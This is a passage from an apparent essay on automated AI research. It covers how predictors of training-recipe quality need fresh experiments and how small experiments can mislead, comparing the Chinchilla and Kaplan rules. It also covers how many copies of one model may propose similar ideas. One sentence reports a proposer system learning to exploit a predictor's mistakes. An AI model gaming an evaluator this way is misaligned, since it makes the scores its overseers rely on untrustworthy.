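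However, judging training recipes has so far required a steady supply of new experiments. Without new results, Lin and colleagues' predictor became worse than guessing once the proposer learned to exploit its mistakes. Small experiments can also be misleading. The Chinchilla rule makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ operations, so results from that scale would have given a predictor almost no evidence for choosing it over the Kaplan rule.

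More AI researchers may not bring a matching variety of ideas either. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models, though he adds that it is probably too early to tell whether this is hurting AI companies. The speedrun offers some support, since almost all the models in Prime Intellect's offline test found similar ideas. If a thousand copies of a model propose much the same experiments, λ is low, and the extra researchers add less to progress than the same number with more varied ideas would.
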